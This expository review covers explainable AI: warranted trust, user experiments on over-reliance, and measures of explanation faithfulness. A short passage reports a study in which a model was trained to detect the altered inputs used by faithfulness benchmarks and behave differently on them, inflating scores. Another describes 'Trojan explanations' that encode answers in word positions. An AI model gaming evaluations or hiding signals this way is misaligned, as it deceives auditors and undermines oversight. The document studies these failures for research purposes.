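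An explanation can therefore succeed by lowering trust. A loan officer who learns that the score depends on postcode, and stops using the score for applicants from P, has warranted distrust, which Jacovi and Miller also count as a goal of explainable AI. Engineers learned decades ago that trusting a system too much or too little is dangerous. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the research to the 1980s, when early studies found that people followed computer advice even when it was clearly wrong. Other operators trusted their control systems too little, which contributed to accidents such as a train crash in Baltimore.

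### Two sources of warranted trust

Jacovi and Miller distinguish two sources of warranted trust in a model by comparing it to a doctor. A patient may trust a doctor because the doctor cites respected studies, or because of a long record of correct diagnoses.

"Intrinsic" trust comes from the model's reasoning. The person has to understand how the model reached its output, and that reasoning has to match their idea of how such a decision should be made. An explanation that is merely plausible fails the first condition. The second condition is easier to overlook. A layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialised medical task without knowing whether the branches make sense. A loan officer who knows the city would object to the postcode term, while a new recruit from elsewhere might think it reasonable.

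"Extrinsic" trust comes from the model's behaviour under evaluation. The evidence can be an expert's verdict, results from real use, or performance on a set of test cases with known answers. Someone who trusts a model for this reason is really trusting the evaluation, so the test cases must resemble future cases, their recorded answers must be correct, and the measure must match the contract. A hospital that checked the cost-based model's cost predictions, and concluded that it found the sickest patients, would have used a sound test of the wrong contract. (Some people argue that a good track record makes explanations unnecessary.)

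An explanation can also make a poor model more useful. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose it is correct for 75% of salaried applicants and 25% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If an explanation revealed this pattern, a loan officer could follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the rest. An officer who knew only the overall accuracy would discard the model. For this reason, Jacovi and Miller say that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

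### Official lists of what makes AI trustworthy

Governments use "trustworthy" more broadly. The European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines in 2019 with seven requirements. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its risk-management framework. The two lists largely overlap:

| EU expert group | NIST |
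|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Transparency | Explainable and interpretable; accountable and transparent |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human agency and oversight | No separate heading |
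| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading |

Jacovi and Miller treat the EU requirements as a source of contracts, which is the most useful way to read both lists. A lender's model could protect privacy and resist attack while discriminating by postcode, and a single verdict of "trustworthy" would hide that. Explainability is only one of several items, so explanations alone do not make a model trustworthy. Neither list has a heading for whether those explanations are faithful. The lists also describe systems, not their users, so an organisation could satisfy every item while its staff trusted the system for bad reasons.

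Some philosophers object to calling AI "trustworthy". In a 2020 article criticizing the EU guidelines, Mark Ryan argued that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On one view of trust, the trusted party must be able to act out of goodwill, and on another, it must be answerable for its actions. A machine meets neither condition. A third view requires only a rational expectation that the other party will perform, which Ryan says is just reliance. He worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. Warren von Eschenbach's *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) locates trust in the wider system of people and institutions around a model. He considers transparency necessary for trust but doubts that explanation methods can make complex models clear to most observers.

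Jacovi and Miller partly accept the distinction between trust and reliance. They reserve "trust" for systems to which users attribute something like intent, and allow that "reliance" may be the right word for other automation. Ryan's point about responsibility is a good one, since a refused loan applicant needs a lender to complain to and cannot hold a formula to account. But it makes little difference to the experiments, most of which record whether people followed a model's advice. Even if this is called reliance, we can still ask whether people rely on the model in the right cases.

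### What people say about their trust

Many studies show participants an explanation and then ask them to rate their trust on a scale. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, points out two problems with this. The researchers usually don't know whether participants should trust the model, so they can't tell whether a higher rating is better. The ratings also record what people say, which often differs from what they do. Miller recommends giving participants a task with something at stake, letting them choose whether to rely on the model, and varying how good the model is.

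*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) shows that a description alone can raise people's trust ratings. In the study, 320 people read short scenarios about AI that helped to set prison sentences or plan meals. They gave higher trust ratings when the text described the model as interpretable or promised information about how its makers had trained and tested it. No model existed, and a company with a bad model could write the same description.

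The link between explanation and trust is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2. They call this moderate, but it means explainability accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied widely between studies, most of which used questionnaires.

*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation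 and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 and 3.60 respectively. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers see this as a way for courts to strengthen their legitimacy. Participants' sense that the court respected them accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. If the contract is that a court should treat people with respect, giving reasons helps the court keep it, and the added trust is partly warranted. But respectful treatment is not evidence that the AI's recommendation was correct. Courts also discover mistakes through appeals, so an explanation does harm if it discourages people with good grounds from appealing. Participants imagined an unfavourable ruling, not a mistaken one, so the study doesn't show whether explanations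 would mainly deter hopeless appeals or justified ones.

### What people do with a clear model

Experiments that record decisions can avoid the weaknesses of ratings. When people make a yes-or-no decision with a model's advice, their accuracy is

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × o

where p is the share of cases in which the advice is right, a is the share of right advice that people follow, and o is the share of wrong advice that they override. Suppose an explanation makes people follow five more recommendations in every hundred, whether or not the advice is right. Then a rises by 0.05 and o falls by 0.05. If the advice is right 80% of the time, accuracy still rises by 3 percentage points, although people have become no better at spotting errors. A study that reports only overall accuracy would count this as a success for explanation.

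*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants looked at apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One group had no model. The other four saw identical predictions but differed in whether the model used two features or eight and whether participants could see its coefficients. The two-feature model was easy to follow because it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

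Participants who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-feature black box. They would have done better to follow it more, because the model was more accurate on average than the people adjusting its predictions. They did report more confidence in the model than users of the black box did, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. That difference did not appear in the second experiment, which repeated the first with lower prices.

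The researchers ended each session with two apartments that the model overvalued. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. Participants who could see the coefficients had the information needed to notice the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated price than those using a black box. The same thing happened in the second experiment.

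Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the clear model disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and removed any significant difference between the clear model and the black box. Participants who saw no warning again did worse with the clear model. These results fit the distraction explanation, though the first two experiments may also have anchored people on their own guesses of what the model would predict.

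The participants received a flat fee whatever they decided. By Jacovi and Miller's standard they had accepted little risk, so the experiments are better evidence of how people take advice than of how they trust. The participants were also laypeople, and an experienced loan officer might spot a strange application at once. Still, the results count against the common assumption that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes.

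### Whether explanations help people spot wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in all the earlier studies that had found explanations helpful, the model was much better than the people it advised. In one, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, people with the model's help reached 74.6%, and the model alone reached 87.0%. Anything that pushed people towards the model's answer would have looked like an improvement, and leaving people out would have improved accuracy further.

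Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. They asked 1,626 participants to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. All the participants with AI help saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a highlight on the words that LIME identified as most influential, and for the logic questions it was a short argument written by a person.

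On the review tasks, participants earned five cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90% right. The model was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it. On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate, people who saw the model's answer and confidence score were 89% accurate, and people who also saw highlighted words were 88% accurate. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence score on any of the three tasks.

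The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an argument for the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, when the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than the confidence-only group. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these participants learned to rely on the model less after seeing it make obvious mistakes.

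The researchers also tried a more cautious design, which explained the model's second choice as well as its first whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed less with the model when it was unsure, as the researchers intended, but they did not always know the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not significantly improve.

These experiments used a language model from 2019, and today's models write far more fluent explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested the same question with GPT-5.1. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car advertisements each, with photographs and technical details, and asked whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. The researchers selected the cars so that the model's advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Half the participants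 also read the model's reasons.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Followed wrong advice | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 9.9 | 12.3 |

Explanations made people significantly more likely to follow right advice. The increase for wrong advice was not significant, and neither was the small increase in the gap between the two. By the formula above, the two changes raise accuracy by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 3 percentage points, mainly because the advice was usually right. People who read the explanations still followed more than six in ten wrong recommendations. Participants were also less accurate than the model, scoring between 62% and 67% depending on what they saw.

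Some participants saw two more assessments from the model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the technical details. People followed the overall advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct. Disagreement between the assessments did not change people's decisions. These participants also received a fixed payment, so a buyer spending real money might be more careful.

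Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the predictions did not improve it further. This result is an average, so some explanations may help and others harm.

### Clinicians with a deliberately biased model

Jacovi and Miller's test requires giving people a systematically bad model, and none of these experiments did. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised trial that did, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed written cases, including chest X-rays, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

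Each clinician diagnosed two cases alone, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate, and the models changed that figure as follows:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
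| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model caused a loss of 11.3 points, much larger than the gain from the standard model. Explanations recovered only about 2.3 points of that loss, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, but explanations of this kind are very unlikely to have been able to undo the whole loss. Regulators had hoped that clinicians would use explanations to detect such errors. Jabbour attributes the failure to how hard the explanations were to use, because a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means about the model.

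The biased model performed poorly on one population of cases, and clinicians had only three such cases in which to notice the problem. A hospital department that used the same model for months might find the pattern, but the model's errors would harm patients in the meantime.

Other medical studies give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies that measured whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one of the more careful experiments, in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a map of the influential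 pixels. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was significant.

Some of the medical evidence is more encouraging. The review of 13 studies found that in some, clinicians' trust fell when the system explained incorrect advice. Explanations should have this effect, but a questionnaire that treated higher trust as better would have recorded it as a failure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports a study that varied whether the recommendations were correct, and clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones.

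Individual clinicians also use explanations differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. But clinicians who found it helpful became more confident about some cases and less about others, while the confidence of the rest hardly changed, a difference that an average over both groups would miss. The study does not establish that the first group's confidence moved in the right direction.

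### Designs that make people check

Explanations that reduce over-reliance tend to make people examine the case for themselves. In a diabetes prediction study that *First Impressions* (2026) cites, people who received explanations with guided reflection relied less on wrong advice and decided more accurately. The reflection may explain much of the improvement. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise kept the explanation the same but removed their clear model's disadvantage by having people estimate the price first, or by drawing their attention to the strange floor plan.

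Mishra and colleagues report that interfaces that force people to think before accepting an answer reduce over-reliance but require more effort. They also report that when an explanation contains inconsistencies, people rely less on the system specifically in the cases where it is wrong. This second effect depends on the inconsistencies being visible, so people lose that clue when a model gives a smooth explanation for a wrong answer.

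*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants who trusted the AI more used its explanations slightly more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence slightly less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations do not prove that trust caused people to check less, but they suggest that a lender should give its officers the pay slips and debt records behind a score, because an officer who reads only the model's reasons cannot find out that a debt on file belongs to someone else.

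Another approach is to tell people that a model may be biased. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to decide whether to grant parole to people in invented profiles. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white men and women, so any difference in treatment between the groups would come from the participants. Everyone made some decisions alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with recommendations plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. With the display, participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone.

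Much of that improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between the groups. Decisions were only marginally fairer than with the same kind of recommendations and no display. The bias figures on the display also came from a random number generator rather than a real model. The experiment therefore shows that a warning about bias can change how people decide, but participants had no way to tell a biased model from a fair one. A parole board that wanted to use such a display would first have to measure its model's bias, and the accuracy of the warnings would depend on that measurement.

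## Faithfulness to what the model does

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked researchers to distinguish the two because many papers had confused them. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, for example, the human-written arguments swayed participants but described nothing the model had computed.

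In some settings, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with sensible reasons, and believes the model based its prediction on them. If the model relied on something else, the judge has no way of knowing.

### Why approval does not measure faithfulness

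Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text classifier with a heat map, which colours each word by its supposed importance. The system colours random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps and distrust the others, so they follow more of the right answers and override more of the wrong ones, as the experimenters in the previous section hoped they would. But the heat maps don't describe how the classifier reached its answers, since it may not have used any of the coloured words. The example is extreme, but any explanations that tend to look more sensible when the model is right will improve users' decisions in the same way.

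Asking people to rate explanations does not measure faithfulness either. People need explanations because they don't know how the model reached its output, so they can judge only whether an explanation sounds right. For the same reason, nobody can write correct explanations to compare against. Researchers sometimes ask people to mark the words that justify the correct answer and then score explanations against those marks, but the marks record how a person would decide. In the loan example, an officer asked to mark the grounds for refusal would probably mark the debt and ignore the postcode, so an explanation that omitted the model's use of the postcode would get a perfect score.

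In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. They trained three models to play a survival game, each with different preferences, and had a language model explain the players' moves. A second language model read each explanation and predicted what the player would do if the situation changed. The researchers then made the change and ran the player to check the prediction. Explanations written without explanation tools scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency and 0.98 for relevance, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct. Giving the first language model SHAP and other tools raised that figure to no more than 18%.

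Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so for a complex model someone can always find an input on which the two differ. (Supporters of interpretable models go further and argue from this that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong.) Researchers had used such counterexamples to reject one method after another. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. It might be faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others. In the loan example, LIME with a steep weighting was faithful near the applicant but not further away.

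### Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

Most measures of faithfulness compare the model's score for the original input with its score for an altered one. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models by Jay DeYoung and colleagues, applies two such measures to explanations that name a set of inputs as the reasons for an output. If s(x) is the model's score in favour of the output and R is the set of named inputs, then

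sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when it is given only the inputs that the explanation names, and comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those inputs are removed. A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the named inputs alone should produce nearly the same score, and high comprehensiveness, because the score should fall sharply without them. Researchers remove inputs from text by deleting words, but in tabular data they have to replace each removed value, so they need a baseline, as SHAP does.

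The refused applicant in the loan example has high debt, lives in P and scores 0.60. The baseline is low debt and an address outside P.

| Reasons named | Score with only these kept | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score with these removed | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Debt and postcode | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

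If the lender gives only one reason, both measures favour debt. That explanation omits the postcode, although the same applicant would have got the loan at an address outside P. Naming debt alone scores as well on comprehensiveness as naming both reasons, so that measure doesn't reflect the omission. Sufficiency reflects it as a loss of 0.35 in the score, but doesn't show that this loss changes the decision.

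Feature attributions need a different measure, because they give numbers for the inputs. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, introduced one called infidelity. It treats the attribution as a forecast of how much the score will fall when inputs change:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the inputs, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. The term φ·I is the drop in the model's output that the attributions predict, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

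The table below applies this to the refused applicant's Shapley values and to LIME with a steep weighting, both from the first section.

| Inputs returned to the baseline | Actual fall in the score | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by steep LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0.60 |
| Postcode | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

If the researcher changes one input at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.031. If all three changes are equally likely, the Shapley values have a lower infidelity than LIME, 0.020 against 0.041. The model and the explanations are the same in both cases, so the choice of changes alone determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

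A developer can also manipulate these measures. Deleting words creates texts unlike those the model learned from, and a program can be trained to recognise them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used this to make a model behave differently whenever it detected a cut-down text. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness score of LIME explanations rose from 0.16 to 0.66, and the score of explanations made of random words rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The model's accuracy on normal texts did not change.

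### When two measures disagree

Accurate measurements can also conflict. Suppose a model scores a case by adding 0.5 if A, B or both are present and 0.2 if C is present. A case with all three scores 0.7.

| Reason named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |
| C | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

Naming A does better on sufficiency, because A alone accounts for most of the score, but naming C does better on comprehensiveness, because removing A changes nothing while B is still there.

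This matters if A and B are two proxies for ethnicity, such as a postcode and a school, and C is a missed payment. A lender that chose its reasons by comprehensiveness would name the missed payment. If a researcher measured infidelity by changing only one input at a time, an attribution of 0 to each proxy and 0.2 to the missed payment would get a perfect score of 0, although the two proxies together contribute 0.5. An auditor would discover their combined effect by removing both at once, but would first have to suspect that they are linked.

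Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can all disagree about explanations of a single decision. They built a model with four yes-or-no inputs and compared three attributions for the same output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they treated the two inputs with the highest attributions as the named reasons.

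| Attributions to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first. The model is ordinary, since adding an input never lowers its score. Dividing all the scores and attributions by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

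### A requirement that the use must complete

In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg had already called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They examined text classifiers in which one part selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the prediction could not have depended on any others.

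But the selecting part might determine the answer itself and signal it through its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the beginning of a text for one answer and near the end for another. The highlighted words would then be the true input to the prediction, but their meaning would play no role in it. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To see whether it could happen, they trained another program to predict the classifiers' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where chance is 50%, it correctly predicted 69% of one classifier's decisions and 54% of another's. This does not prove that the classifiers signaled answers this way, but nothing in their design prevented it. People who see highlighted words assume that the model used their meaning, but the accepted definition of faithfulness did not require this.

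Shanklin and colleagues developed this idea into a general account of why measures disagree. They rewrote eight existing measures in one form:

faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))]

A researcher who uses this form makes three choices. One is which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original x. Another is the rule ℓ, which determines what change in the score counts in the explanation's favour. The last is the method 𝒜 of combining the results, usually an average. The explanation itself enters through the choice of altered inputs, through the rule, or both. The eight measures fall into three groups:

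| What a faithful explanation must get right | Measures |
|---|---|
| The attributions match the changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation |
| Changing the named inputs moves the score | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve; prediction gap on important features |
| The named inputs support the score, or changing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency; insertion curve; prediction gap on unimportant features |

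Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they test different meanings of an explanation. They reject differences in precision as the cause, since each rewritten formula ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The measures also all use the model's scores to determine whether an explanation is right. Someone who reads "high debt" on a refusal might understand that the refusal depended on the debt, or that the debt was enough to cause it. In the loan example, the refusal did depend on the debt, but debt alone was not enough. "High debt" is therefore accurate on the first reading and inaccurate on the second, and nothing in the wording shows which reading is right. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement unless the purpose of the explanation is specified.

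On this account, sufficiency and comprehensiveness disagree over A, B and C because they measure different things. An investigator who wants to know whether proxies for ethnicity alone could produce a high score should use sufficiency, which favours naming A. An applicant who wants to know which single change would lower the score needs comprehensiveness, which correctly favours C.

A drawback of the account is that a lender that prefers to leave out the postcode can look for a purpose that favours a measure that lets it do so. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices, and they try this out on a bank's method for choosing the reasons it gives when refusing credit. Publishing the choices protects applicants only if someone other than the lender checks them. The account also covers neither tests that alter or retrain the model nor the view that an explanation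 must match the model's internal computation.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Some tests of explanation methods are much less strict than these measures. At a minimum, an explanation should change when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this for saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images. The researchers replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting with the layers closest to the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on the model should change completely.

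Another check was to shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network on them. The network memorised the wrong labels, with more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but learned no real connection between images and labels. If a map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot be explaining such a connection.

Two methods passed both checks: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and GradCAM, which highlights broad regions. Guided Backprop, which alters the gradient calculation to keep only positive signals, failed. Its crisp, attractive pictures barely changed as the researchers randomised the network. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model.

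Results for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised much of the network, but the signs of the attributions, which distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it, changed almost as soon as randomisation began. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a real explanation.

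Later work weakened the case against Guided Backprop. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that many test images contain only one object. If both a trained and a random network respond mainly to that object, their maps will look alike even when the method describes each network correctly. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, a network was given two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to identify the one that belonged to a certain group. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for a random one. Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed the check on these tasks.

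Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that a method that outputs random pixels scores very well on the randomization check because its map is different every time. They also showed that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the layers near the output are randomized. If the earlier layers pass on no signal from a patch of grass, the later ones cannot respond to it, so the grass should stay blank on the map. When they blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop did much better than the plain gradient. The two kinds of test ranked the methods in opposite orders.

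Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text. Researchers still use the checks with adjustments. For example, *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits one of the original similarity measures because of the problems Binder and colleagues found. Neither Binder and colleagues nor Yona and Greenfeld dispute that a method that ignores the model cannot explain it, so a well-designed check can disqualify a method. However, passing the check is only weak evidence of faithfulness, and the results are a poor basis for ranking methods.

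### Impossibility theorems

Other researchers have looked for proofs that whole classes of methods must fail. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied a common use of attributions, predicting how the output would change if one input changed slightly. Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the baseline value and the attributions add up to the model's output. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

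Researchers usually present these properties as strengths. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, uses completeness and similar axioms as a primary tool for comparing methods. But completeness tells us little about how a small change in an input would affect the output. Suppose two models use only income, and each gives an applicant a risk of 0.60 and has an average risk of 0.40 over the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.20 in both. Yet a slightly higher income could raise this applicant's risk in one model and lower it in the other, and nobody could tell which from the attribution.

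Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this to models with many inputs. They imagine a user who has only the attribution and must choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "raising this input raises the score" and "raising this input lowers it". Specificity is the chance that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that the user rejects it when the other is true. Both refer to the worst case among the possible models. For any complete and linear method,

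specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant, then adjusts each one far from the applicant, where part of the baseline lies, until both receive the same attribution.

The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough for such adjustments. These include neural networks of reasonable size but not linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. The inputs must also take more than a few values, so the theorem does not cover the yes-or-no inputs of the loan example. Most importantly, the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that an attribution does not guarantee how a model responds to small changes, but attributions might be more reliable for the models that lenders train.

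Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions showed which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they describe the model's behaviour near the case. On images, every method was close to guessing. These results make the theorem harder to dismiss as a curiosity, though the networks were small. SHAP values were never meant to predict the effect of a small change, so the results count against people who read them that way, as in a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite.

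Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It also proves a positive result for attributions to groups of inputs. In the example with A and B, a group attribution would give one number to the postcode and the school together.

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider what happens when a lender retrains its model. They give a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining, and order every input without ties. Two equally good models can differ in which of two related inputs they rely on more, so a ranking that stays the same and has no ties must misdescribe one of them.

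Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If the lender retrains it on the same data with different random settings, SHAP may rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%.

This theorem still allows a faithful explanation of a single refusal. The lender used one model to assess the applicant, and Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP computes that model's Shapley values correctly. The theorem is a bigger problem for an auditor who examines one model and concludes that the lender's method relies on income more than on a proxy for ethnicity, because retraining could reverse the ranking. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it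 describes the collection of models and may misdescribe the one used to refuse the applicant.

### Asking the model directly

To address the failures they found, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs. In one example, a user wants to know whether any of ten pixels in a watermark affects an image classifier. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of input features being tested, so this works only for narrow questions. Most questions about a refused loan are narrow. For example, resubmitting the application with a different postcode takes only one extra run.

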